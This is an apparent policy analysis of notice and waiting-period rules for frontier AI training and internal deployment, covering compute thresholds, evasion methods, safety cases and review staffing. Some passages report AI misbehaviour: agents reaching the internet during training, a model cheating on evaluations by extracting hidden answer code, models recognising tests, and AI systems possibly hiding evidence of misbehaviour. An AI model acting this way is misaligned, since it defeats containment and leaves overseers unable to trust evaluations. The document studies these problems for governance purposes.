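The event determines when a developer must file. A threshold determines which developers and models the rule covers.

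Developers plan training compute in advance, but counting it is not straightforward. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include work repeated after a failure, or the compute used to generate artificial training data. If the example run failed on day 40 and restarted from a copy saved on day 30, the ten repeated days alone would use 1.7 × 10^26 operations, more than the usual threshold.

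Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base coverage on a company's annual spending on AI research or computing. Such a test is harder to game, and it would cover small but capable models like OpenAI's o1-mini, which almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. However, a spending test only identifies the company, so the law still has to name the event that requires notice. The test should also count planned spending, or a well-funded newcomer could finish its first large run before its accounts showed that it was covered.

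Measured capability works better as a trigger for notice before internal deployment than for notice before training, because test results aren't available until training has begun. Experts also disagree about how to measure some dangerous traits.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains why compute may give regulators less warning than it used to. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns general abilities from a huge body of text. When most progress came from larger pretraining runs, officials could track who was buying the chips and roughly forecast the results, because performance rose predictably with compute and data. Both become harder if progress comes from better algorithms, or from letting a model "reason" for longer when someone uses it. Officials might also have more companies to watch, because more could reach the frontier. Caputo recommends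 more transparency, monitoring of other inputs and more expertise inside government.

Caputo wrote in January 2025, when large pretraining runs seemed to be yielding smaller gains, and called the shift likely but not certain. Developers still plan some very large runs in advance. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for succeeding, was on hold. A rule requiring notice before training could cover such a run, but only if the law counts reinforcement learning as training.

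### Staying below a compute line

The example run is 17 times the usual 10^26 threshold. Its developer could still try to stay below the threshold by dividing the work into pieces that are counted separately, or by aiming for a somewhat weaker model.

| Method | What the developer does | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a run | Divides the work into 18 "projects" of 9.6 × 10^25 each, using several cloud providers | Add all compute that contributes to the same model, whoever owns the chips |
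| Extending an old model | Trains a 9 × 10^25 model with another 9 × 10^25 | Count from the first day of the original training: 1.8 × 10^26 |
| Expanding a small model | Uses its weights as the start of a larger one, and trains that with 6 × 10^25 | Correct for the compute saved |
| Distillation | Trains a new model on a stronger model's outputs, with 5 × 10^25 | Multiply by up to ten: 5 × 10^26 |
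| Heavy reinforcement learning | Pretrains with 9 × 10^25, adds 9 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, and reports only the pretraining | Count both, including the compute that generates practice answers |

The corrections for expansion and distillation come from Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. They estimate that expansion saves 20% to 76% of the compute, but warn that their estimates rest on experiments that were not designed to measure such savings. The run in the table would be equivalent to between 7.5 × 10^25 and 2.5 × 10^26 operations from scratch. That range includes the threshold, so a law would have to pick one figure for the saving. If distillation saves a factor of ten, the example model would be equivalent to 1.7 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold. But multiplying the compute of distilled models by ten would also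 lower the effective threshold to 10^25 for anyone who trains on another model's outputs, which could bring in many small firms. Limiting the correction to companies above a spending level would avoid that.

Splitting is harder to detect than to define. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes a model trained over the internet on separate machines that synchronized only once every 38 minutes. Such long gaps make it harder for a cloud provider to recognize that it is hosting part of a larger run. A counting rule works for developers who report honestly, but the regulator needs reports from owners of large clusters to catch the others. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that even these reports fail if developers can train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters. Governments could then monitor smaller clusters, but that would be more intrusive.

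Counting training compute doesn't capture the capability a model gains by using more compute per answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute when the model is run can replace about 99% of the training compute. Within limits, a model trained with 1.7 × 10^25 operations might therefore match the example model. They suggest counting this compute too, but a developer can't know in advance how much its users will use. It would be simpler to test the model at the highest setting the developer plans to allow. *Beyond Training* (2026) likewise treats training compute as a useful first screen that does not cover what happens after training.

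### Which modifications need a notice

If ten developers each updated a model every week and had to file each time, the regulator would receive 520 notices a year instead of the 5 to 20 expected for new training runs. The law therefore needs a test for which changes are major enough to require notice.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a covered model as new if a developer fine-tuned it (trained it further on selected data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The example developer's cluster would perform that many operations in 42 hours. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting fine-tuning toward the threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. As a test for modifications, 15% would be too loose for very large models, since it would allow 2.6 × 10^26 operations on the example run. A fixed amount of 10^26 operations, about 6% of the run, looks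 like a reasonable compromise today, though it will need regular revision.

Compute alone would miss many important changes. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and removing a safeguard may take none. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for instance, used the same underlying model with very different safeguards. A developer should have to file again when:

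- further training since its last notice totals more than 10^26 operations;
- the model passes a capability mark that the previous version did not;
- it plans to weaken a safeguard described in its last notice;
- it plans to give the model much wider access, such as unsupervised use of the internet, or to publish the weights.

The developer would record other changes in a log that the regulator can inspect. Compute would be totaled from the last notice, so the developer could not avoid filing by making many small updates. The rule should never delay a change that only tightens safeguards, because the delay would leave known weaknesses open. For updates that a developer can specify in advance, the rule could also borrow from the FDA's change control plans for medical devices.

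### One notice before training, another before internal use

The training notice would apply to any run expected to exceed 10^26 operations under the counting rules above. It would be short and mainly cover security, containment and the results that would lead the developer to stop.

The developer would file the deployment notice before anyone used the model, or any snapshot of it, for anything other than training and contained testing. It would cover every model that had needed a training notice, as well as any model that reached the capability mark, however little compute it used, if its developer was above the spending level. Training and contained testing could continue during the wait, so the example developer's chips would not stand idle. Public release would need no further notice unless it involved one of the changes listed above.

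A notice before internal use can come too late, since OpenAI's agents reached the internet during training, when only the training notice would have applied. The design therefore depends on that short notice containing enough detail for an official to question the containment plan, and on the regulator having the power to halt the run later. OpenAI's own review found that its existing monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but the company was not running it on those tests. An official reading the training notice could have asked whether the tests would be monitored.

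Enforcement is another weakness. Outsiders can't see when employees start using a new model, so the regulator would depend on access logs, inspections and whistleblowers. Testing is also hard to distinguish from use, because a developer may learn a lot about a model by giving it real work. A strict definition of testing would slow some safety research, but a loose one would let a company call months of ordinary use a test.

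Companies will also complain about waiting twice. The design would produce roughly 10 to 40 notices for 5 to 20 training runs a year, plus those for major changes and for capable models below the compute line. That is probably still manageable. The burden depends more on whether the developer can file early and keep working during each wait. Someone who trusts companies to contain their models could reasonably drop the training notice, but the regulator would then have no say until the weights existed and thieves could copy them.

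### Signs of a badly set trigger

A regulator should check for these patterns at least once a year:

- Developers report many runs just below the line. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to have an incentive to do this, and it suggests that the counting rules are too loose or the line too easy to avoid.
- Models that needed no notice score as high on dangerous capabilities as models that did.
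- Serious incidents involve models that the regulator had never heard of.
- Most notices concern routine updates, and officials rarely have a question about them.
- Developers often commit to an activity before they file, so that a wait disrupts work already under way.
- Lawyers spend more time arguing over whether the event has happened than over whether the model is safe.

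## Deciding what the notice must show

Before training there is no model to test, so the law has to specify what a notice should show instead. It can accept whatever evidence the developer has, require an argument that the plan is safe, or require a comparison with an earlier model. For a training notice, an argument about security, containment and monitoring seems the most workable, because officials can inspect those before the model exists. Comparison is useful only as a shortcut for models weaker than one already reviewed, or barely different from it.

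### What exists before and after training

| Subject | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and data | Plans | Records of the actual run |
| Capabilities | Forecasts, and results for earlier models | Tests of the model itself |
| Behavior | Results for earlier models | Tests, and logs from contained trials |
| Security and containment | Systems that an official can inspect | The same systems, and a record of any incidents |
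| Conditions for stopping | A promise | Whether the developer kept it |

The information in the middle column should be easy for a company to supply. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, points out that a company planning a frontier run already knows when, where and how it will train. The data plan can reveal particular dangers. For instance, if the training data include biological sequences, the model may learn biology that someone could misuse.

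Officials can also check the figures against each other. The example cluster performs 2 × 10^20 operations a second, so it would take about 23 days to perform 4 × 10^26 operations. If a notice gave that total for a 100-day run, about 77 days of computing would be unexplained.

Security and containment are the most checkable items, but, as the Hugging Face breach showed, a developer's own word on them is not enough.

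A stopping condition gives little protection if the developer can drop it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays the advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's revised safety policy abandoned its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company may well need flexibility in a voluntary policy, but if a regulator lets a training run go ahead because of a stopping condition, that condition needs to bind the developer until the run ends. It should also state the test, the score that triggers a stop, and how quickly training must stop.

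### How well developers can forecast capabilities

Developers usually train a series of small models before a large one and measure their loss, which is roughly how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. They then extrapolate with a formula called a scaling law. The most widely used form, given in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), is

L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the amount of training data. The developer fits the other five numbers to the small runs. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink and the loss approaches e, the error that increasing them further cannot remove.

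A regulator wants to know about abilities such as hacking, and predicting these from a model's loss is much harder. Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalyzed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reported a more optimistic result, with a formula that works directly from the training budget and predicts benchmark accuracy well.

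Differences in setup may explain part of the disagreement. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that models with the same loss have similar abilities, even with different architectures, as long as the mix of training data stays the same. Developers often change the mix between generations, and they also train models further after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research showing that this further training produces large differences between models that used similar amounts of compute.

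Some abilities also appear abruptly. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps and the model must get every one right. At 80% reliability per step it succeeds about 1% of the time (0.8^20), at 95% about 36%, and at 99% about 82%. A developer that measured only completed attacks would see almost no successes in its small models and then a sharp rise in larger ones. It could forecast better by measuring reliability on the individual steps.

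Forecasts are therefore worth requiring, along with their error range and the results of the small runs they are based on. Trial runs at 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% of the example's compute would cost about $13 million in total. But the developer would still be extrapolating to a run with 100 times the compute of the largest trial, and nobody should approve a run just because the forecast looks mild.

### Accepting the data that exist

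The lightest evidence rule, modeled on the chemicals law, might read:

> The developer must submit every test result, forecast and incident record it holds that bears on the dangers of the planned model. It need not carry out new tests.

The example developer would send test results for its previous model, data from its trial runs and records of any containment failures. Sending these is quick and leaves little room for argument about whether the notice is complete. The word "holds" should cover anything any team in the company knows, since staff at OpenAI noticed some of the unintended internet access weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

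The rule rewards a company for not testing its models. A developer that had never tested for hacking ability could file a nearly empty notice that was legally complete, just as most premanufacture notices once arrived without test data. EPA could at least compare a new chemical with similar ones, but most of the past cases useful to an AI regulator would belong to the company filing the notice.

### Asking for a safety case

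A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a training notice, the "use" is training and contained testing:

The developer must submit a reasoned argument that the run and its contained tests will not cause a catastrophe. It must give the evidence for each step, the strongest evidence against it, and the results that would make the developer stop.

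The example developer might argue that:

1. no outsider or single employee can copy the weights;
2. the model cannot reach outside systems from the training or test environment;
3. tests every ten days would reveal a dangerous ability before the model could use it to defeat the security or containment;
4. the developer will stop the run if a result passes the limits in the notice.

An official can examine the first two steps before the training run starts. The third still depends partly on forecasting, because the run adds 1.7 × 10^26 operations between tests. If the developer can't show that this much training is unlikely to produce a dangerous jump in capability, it should test more often.

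Before internal deployment, the argument has to cover much more, including how the model behaves when it has real work and real access. Anthropic's published reports are the best evidence of how well a developer can make that argument today. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* described the company's 2025 pilot report as the first in which a developer had made something like a safety case for a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is more ambitious. It has over 60 pages on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and bases its case on eight main claims. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, unknown misalignment across many situations is very unlikely.

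METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

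METR's review was relatively lightweight. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. With more access, METR might have found better evidence or more problems.

An earlier review shows in more detail how a confident conclusion can rest on thin evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in the survey:

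- The key question asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as anything below 50%.
- Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic then contacted those five, but not the others, to clarify.
- One of the five never directly answered the question.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It also had other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A regulator deciding before release would not have had those months of public use.

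Better surveys are easy to design, but some of the other problems are harder. METR (2026) disagreed with another Anthropic report, on sabotage by Opus 4.6, mainly about evaluation awareness. If a model can tell that it is being tested, good behavior in a test is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Outsiders also see only part of the material. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative.

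Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that safety cases are the right thing to ask for yet. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce and publish much more raw evidence. A drafter can accommodate this by requiring companies to submit their underlying results along with the argument, so that officials can draw their own conclusions. But if Cotra is right, a regulator that insists on a convincing safety case before internal deployment will, for now, have to reject most of the cases it receives or lower its standard.

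### Asking for equivalence to an earlier model

An equivalence rule borrowed from medical devices looks attractive because it gives officials a narrower question:

> The developer may rely on an earlier, reviewed model if the new one has the same intended use, raises no new safety questions, and is at least as safe.

"Same intended use" means very little for a general-purpose model. A broad description such as "answering questions and carrying out tasks on a computer" covers every frontier model, and a law could never list every use individually. It would be better to compare conditions of use. The new model would need to have no wider group of users than the old one, no additional tools, no longer periods of unsupervised work, no weaker safeguards and no new role in AI research.

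"No new questions of safety" contains a trap. Suppose reviewers asked whether the example developer's previous model could break into a company's network, and found that it could not. The new model can. The developer could truthfully say that this is the same question, since the reviewers asked it last time. But last time the model was safe because it lacked the ability, and now everything depends on whether the safeguards hold. A workable definition would be:

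> A new model raises a new safety question if the reason for accepting the earlier model no longer applies, or if the tests used on the earlier model can no longer determine whether the new one is safe.

Most new frontier models would fail this definition, and they probably should. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about its July models mainly because their capabilities were limited, and that reason wouldn't apply to a more capable successor. A model would also fail if its tests were saturated, as those for Opus 4.6 were.

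Comparison works much better when the new model is weaker than the old one. According to the article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the EU's code lets a company skip external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, judged partly by benchmark results. A speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a company that trains three sizes of model together. Once the company has shown that the largest is safe, it has little left to do for the two smaller ones if they get similar safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, as METR describes it, applied its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to future models within a stated scope. The reliability of that approach depends on how narrowly the company defines the scope.

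Forward comparison also invites predicate chains like the one that led to the ASR XL hip. Suppose a fully reviewed model succeeds at 20% of the 100 tasks in a hacking test, and its successor's true success rate is 25%. The measured difference is typically off by about 6 points by chance, so the developer can honestly report no clear increase. After six such steps the success rate is 50%, and no reviewer has seen a significant change. Limiting how much compute can grow at each step doesn't solve this. If each model could use 50% more than its predecessor, a chain could get from GPT-4 to the example run in 11 steps (1.5^11 ≈ 86).

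The remedy is to compare every new model with the last one that had a full review, not only with its immediate predecessor. By the third step, the gap on the hacking test would be 15 points, which would probably be detectable with 100 tasks. A model should also stop serving as the reference after a set time or a serious incident.

None of this helps much before training, when the new model has no scores. The example developer could only compare one plan with another, and a promise to use the same security as last time is not reassuring if the new model is much better at defeating it.

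### Does drug-style approval suit AI?

These difficulties are part of a larger dispute about whether government approval can work for frontier AI at all. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a rule that requires a minimum of experiments and makes government permission depend at least partly on them. They conclude that a simple copy of the drug system would fit frontier AI poorly because the product is hard to define, nobody can attach reliable probabilities to the harms, risks can spread from one person or system to others, and many actors share the work of building and deploying a model. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule approval out, since better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could ease some of these problems.

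A notice before training partly avoids the problem of defining the product, because it concerns a planned activity. At deployment, an official would still have to decide whether models such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, were one product or two. Deep uncertainty is harder to avoid, and it counts most against a rule that requires proof of safety. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, floated such a rule in spring 2026 when he said advanced systems might have to be "proven safe" like drugs. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) accepted that the cybersecurity concerns behind the idea were legitimate but called government approval the wrong response.

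*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* adds that paperwork favors large companies and that requiring approval for speech-generating tools resembles prior restraint (government censorship before publication). The paperwork objection is weak for a training run that costs $960 million, but it would matter if the rule applied to small firms. The speech objection seems stronger against a wait before release than against one before training or internal use, when the company is not yet offering the model to the public.

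On the other side, AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) drew on the agency's history to support more scrutiny before products reach the market, and devoted a chapter to the difficulties. In a forum discussion of the same title, one reader objected that the report ignored the harm the FDA does to innovation. Another answered that the report was about preventing harm to the people a technology affects. In July 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the more limited point that an FDA-style process, whatever its faults, has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, which the White House's improvised review of models did not have to do.

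Carpenter and Ezell's doubts are a good reason not to ask a regulator to certify that a model is safe. They are a much weaker objection to having the regulator check whether the developer has supplied the evidence that its own plan depends on.

### Who pays for missing evidence

It is better to let the regulator object on the ground of "insufficient information". Otherwise, officials must prove danger using whatever the developer has sent them, and the public bears the risk of everything nobody tested. Such an objection could cost the developer up to $9.6 million for each day its chips stand idle, but the developer controls the model and can usually run the missing test sooner and more cheaply than anyone else. Developers would also no longer gain by skipping tests.

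A separate power to order tests is a poor substitute for requiring evidence in the notice if officials must show danger before using it. One route to compulsory testing under the chemicals law (Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 2603*) requires EPA to find both that information is insufficient and that a chemical may present an unreasonable risk. An agency may struggle to show such a risk without the data the tests would provide.

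If officials could object over any missing information, they could stop every training run, because no developer can show in advance how the finished model will behave. The law should therefore let them object only when the notice lacks information that they need to judge the developer's argument and that the developer has or could reasonably produce before the activity starts.

| What is missing from the example notice | Could the developer supply it before training? | Consequence |
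|---|---|---|
| Test results for its previous model | Yes, from its files or with new tests | Ground for objection |
| Evidence that the test environment is sealed | Yes, by having someone try to break out | Ground for objection |
| Small trial runs behind a capability forecast | Yes, for about $13 million | Ground for objection if the safety argument relies on the forecast |
| Test results for the finished model | No | Not a ground, but officials can require tests during the run |

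The finished model exists at deployment, so the last row also becomes a ground for objection. A regulator that read Anthropic's August report as METR did could then have demanded more evidence about models that METR thought were probably low-risk. Companies would call that a needless delay, and they might be right about those models, but the safety margin may already be thin. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

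## Setting the length of the waiting period

Officials need time to use the evidence in a notice, and recent experience suggests that 30 days is enough for a first look at a frontier model but not for a thorough review. The most workable rule is probably 30 days for every notice, with one extension of up to 60 days for the few internal deployments that need closer study. Even then, the regulator would need enough staff and a way to sort the notices.

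### What has to fit into 30 days

| Days | Before training | Before internal deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Check that the notice is complete | The same |
| 4–20 | Inspect security, and try to break out of the test environment | Test the model, and repeat some of the developer's tests |
| 21–26 | Experts weigh the evidence and question the developer | The same |
| 27–30 | Decide, and write any order | The same |

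The testing stage has about 12 working days, far too few to repeat all of a developer's tests. For example, the first 70 pages of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover subjects such as deception, attempts to get around safeguards, and how easily a monitor can catch misbehavior, and the tests for the most dangerous capabilities come after that. Officials would have to pick a few results to check, choosing those that the developer's safety argument depends on most.

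METR carried out most of the reviews whose length is public, and its *Updates* page lists many of them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the longest review was staffed. In the shortest review, METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, ran five tasks and called the result preliminary.

| Work | Time |
|---|---|
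| METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 business days of access |
| One METR employee's mock attack on Anthropic's internal monitoring | 3 weeks |
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 days from report to published review |
| US government testing of GPT-5.6 | About 6 weeks from first access to public release |
| METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | 11 weeks, with about 2.5 full-time staff |

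Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would allow time for roughly the work in the first row of the table, and the 90 days at the top of Amodei's proposed range would allow time for the work in the last row. But the reviews in the table had different aims, and the 29-day and six-week figures include time when nobody was testing.

A test can also fail to give a usable answer. METR (2026) began measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol handled long software tasks, but the result depended heavily on how the testers treated the model's cheating. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Officials who ran into this problem on day 20 of a waiting period would need more time or a different test.

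The tester may have to stop work during the waiting period. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest hacking evaluations because of the test incident it reported in August 2026. It could resume most of its evaluation work only around October 1, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A 30-day wait could have begun and ended during that pause. A regulator that relies on one tester should therefore have a second under contract.

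Reviews by different governments should run at the same time. If two governments each want 30 days, the developer waits 30 days if the reviews start together and 60 if they run one after the other. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to give Britain's AISI new models before release, but reversed that request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A notice law should explicitly allow the developer to share the model with other governments' testers during the wait.

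### What the wait costs the developer

The earlier figure of $288 million for a 30-day wait assumes that the example developer files on the day its chips are ready and leaves them idle. On the same assumption, 90 days cost $864 million, or 90% of the chip cost of the whole run. Filing earlier reduces the cost:

cost = $9.6 million × (W − L) × (1 − u)

Here W is the length of the wait in days, L is the number of days from filing until the chips are ready, and u is the share of the chips' cost that the developer recovers by using them for other work. If L is at least W, no chip time is lost.

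| Wait | Filed before the chips are ready | Recovered through other work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0 days | Nothing | $288 million |
| 90 days | 0 days | Nothing | $864 million |
| 90 days | 60 days | Nothing | $288 million |
| 90 days | 60 days | Half | $144 million |
| 90 days | 90 days or more | Does not matter | $0 |

Installing 200,000 chips takes months, so a developer building a new cluster can usually file in time. Filing in time is harder for a developer that wants to start a new run on an existing cluster as soon as the last one ends, especially if the last one fails early. It is also harder for a newcomer that rents chips at short notice, or a developer that changes its plan late enough to need a new notice. While they wait, these developers can still use the chips for other work, such as small experiments or serving customers.

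A developer could file a placeholder notice early, when it has barely designed the run, then let the 30 days pass and settle the details afterwards. The law can discourage this by making the permission lapse if training has not begun within six months, and by requiring a new notice if the security, containment or stopping conditions change for the worse.

During a wait before internal deployment, the developer can still use its chips for other work. It can't use the new model, though, and that use may be worth more than the chips' time, but its value is much harder to estimate.

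### How many reviewers the rule needs

Suppose the regulator receives 30 notices a year, and each takes one of its four review teams 45 working days. A team works about 250 days a year, so four teams clear

4 × 250 ÷ 45 ≈ 22 notices.

The backlog would grow by about 8 notices a year and reach about 23 after three years, more than the teams can clear in a year. EPA's experience with new chemicals shows that a backlog like this can last for years. The 45 days are an assumption, but not an excessive one, since METR's study of one question at one company took 11 weeks.

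| Change | Team days per notice, on average | Notices cleared a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 22 |
| Six teams instead of four | 45 | 33 |
| AI tools cut review time by a third | 30 | 33 |
| Half the notices go on a 10-day track | 27.5 | 36 |
| Every notice gets 10 days, and a third get 35 more | 21.7 | 46 |

Hiring alone would not make a 30-day limit workable, because a review of 45 working days takes nine weeks even if a team starts on the day the notice arrives. The last row fits the limit much better, because every notice gets a first look within 30 days and only about 10 a year need the extension.

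Six teams also have less spare capacity than the table suggests, because notices tend to arrive in bunches. If notices arrive at random and each occupies a team for exactly 45 days, the average wait for a free team is about 28 working days, by a standard queueing approximation. A seventh team would cut that to about 6. Even at $1 million a person, a team of five would cost about as much in a year as the example developer spends on chips in half a day, so a legislature could reasonably fund the seventh team through fees.

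Sorting notices into tracks is cheaper than hiring more reviewers, but officials may send a dangerous model down the short track. They should fully review models with a large jump in capability, a recent incident or much wider access than before, plus a few of the rest chosen at random. If the random reviews keep finding problems that officials missed at first, the initial check isn't thorough enough.

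AI tools can speed up the review of logs and test data. METR used the free tokens it got from Anthropic mostly for data analysis during its 11-week study. Interviews and site visits won't get much faster, however, and the tools need supervision. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehavior, which is a good reason not to let a developer's model summarize the logs of its own conduct.

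Some of the work can happen before the notice arrives. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Evaluators who already know a company's systems don't have to spend the first week learning them. But people who work beside a company's staff for months may become too sympathetic to it, so the regulator should rotate them.

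### When the period starts, stops and ends

| Rule | Purpose | Likely abuse | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start when the notice is complete | Avoids wasting days on an empty file | The regulator keeps finding trivial gaps | Three days to list everything missing |
| Stop the clock | Gives the developer time to answer | The regulator sends a late question to gain time | One combined request, and at most 30 days stopped |
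| Extend | Allows a full review | Extensions become routine | Once, up to 60 days, for internal deployment only, with written reasons |
| Clear early | Frees low-risk projects | Companies lobby for favors | Published criteria and a minimum wait of 10 days |

Reviewers often need more information. METR needed answers to more than two dozen questions to review the research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. If a regulator sent 24 questions one at a time and each stopped the clock for three days, the wait would grow by 72 days. Sending them all in a single request avoids that. The regulator should also publish the total wait in calendar days, because the FDA's device reviews look much faster when the count excludes time spent waiting for companies.

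A developer can also abuse a stopped clock by answering slowly while it looks for a way to avoid an objection. If an answer changes the safety argument, the reviewers may have to start again. METR, for example, wrote two versions of its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, one for the February 11 text and one for the March 3 text. Officials should get at least 10 more days after a major amendment.

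With these limits, the example developer would wait at most 60 days before training (30 days plus 30 with the clock stopped), unless it amended the notice. Leaving its chips idle for all 60 days would cost $576 million. The maximum wait before internal deployment would be 120 days. An extension makes less sense before training because officials would still have no model to test during the extra month.

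The start of the waiting period is harder to define for internal deployment, because a model changes every day during training. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that the developer file a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor so that it can't later swap in a different version unnoticed. Nobody could use that version for anything except safety testing until a set number of days had passed, perhaps 10 at first and eventually 90. Training could continue, because blocking it would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

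Suppose the example developer files a hash of its current version on day 80 and the wait is 30 days. It could use that version on day 110, but it could not use the model finished on day 100 until day 130. If the law let the earlier wait count for the finished model, officials would have tested a version trained with 3.5 × 10^26 fewer operations. But if every small update required a full new wait, the developer would always be using a version at least 30 days old. The thresholds for major modifications described earlier could determine which later versions need their own wait.

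The same proposal includes an emergency exception that would let the auditor allow the early release of one named version to deal with a specific incident, for instance when a harmful model is already causing damage and a patched one could counter it. That seems sensible, provided the permission ends with the incident.

### What deadlines do to decisions

A deadline can make a decision worse as well as faster. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for reviewing new drugs. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals then bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times:

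| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| A new "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer dropped at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means the odds of withdrawal were five and a half times as high. The intervals are wide because few drugs had these problems, so the true effect could be small. The drugs decided at the last minute may also have been the hardest to judge, in which case they might have had more problems under any timetable.

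FDA staff replied in the same journal that the study contained data errors and that the agency's own records did not support the finding. Carpenter and colleagues defended their conclusion, and a 2012 analysis again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. The bunching is easier to accept than the size of the harm, because the FDA's device decisions bunch before their goal in the same way.

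In *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, Gersen and O'Connell (2008) describe how an agency with a fixed budget can meet a deadline by taking staff from work that has none, or by cutting procedure. An AI regulator would have a deadline for reviewing each notice but none for monitoring training runs already under way. Its managers would be tempted to move staff from monitoring to review, even though the power to halt a run depends on somebody watching it. The legislature should therefore fund the two jobs separately.

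A longer waiting period doesn't remove the last-minute rush, but an interim deadline can reduce it. If reviewers must report their main concerns by day 20 of a 30-day period, officials have 10 days to deal with them before the period ends. The regulator should also check whether models cleared in the last three days later cause more incidents than those cleared earlier.

### What a delay buys when progress is speeding up

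A waiting period set as a fixed number of days may be based on a slower pace of model improvement than the current one. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

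At twice the old pace of progress, the frontier moves twice as far during each day of review. METR published its review of the research risks from Anthropic's July 15 models 113 days after that date, which at the doubled pace equals about 226 days of progress at the earlier rate. Faster progress may also bring more notices. If they rose from 30 a year to 60, four teams could clear only 46 of them, even with the system of first looks and selective full reviews.

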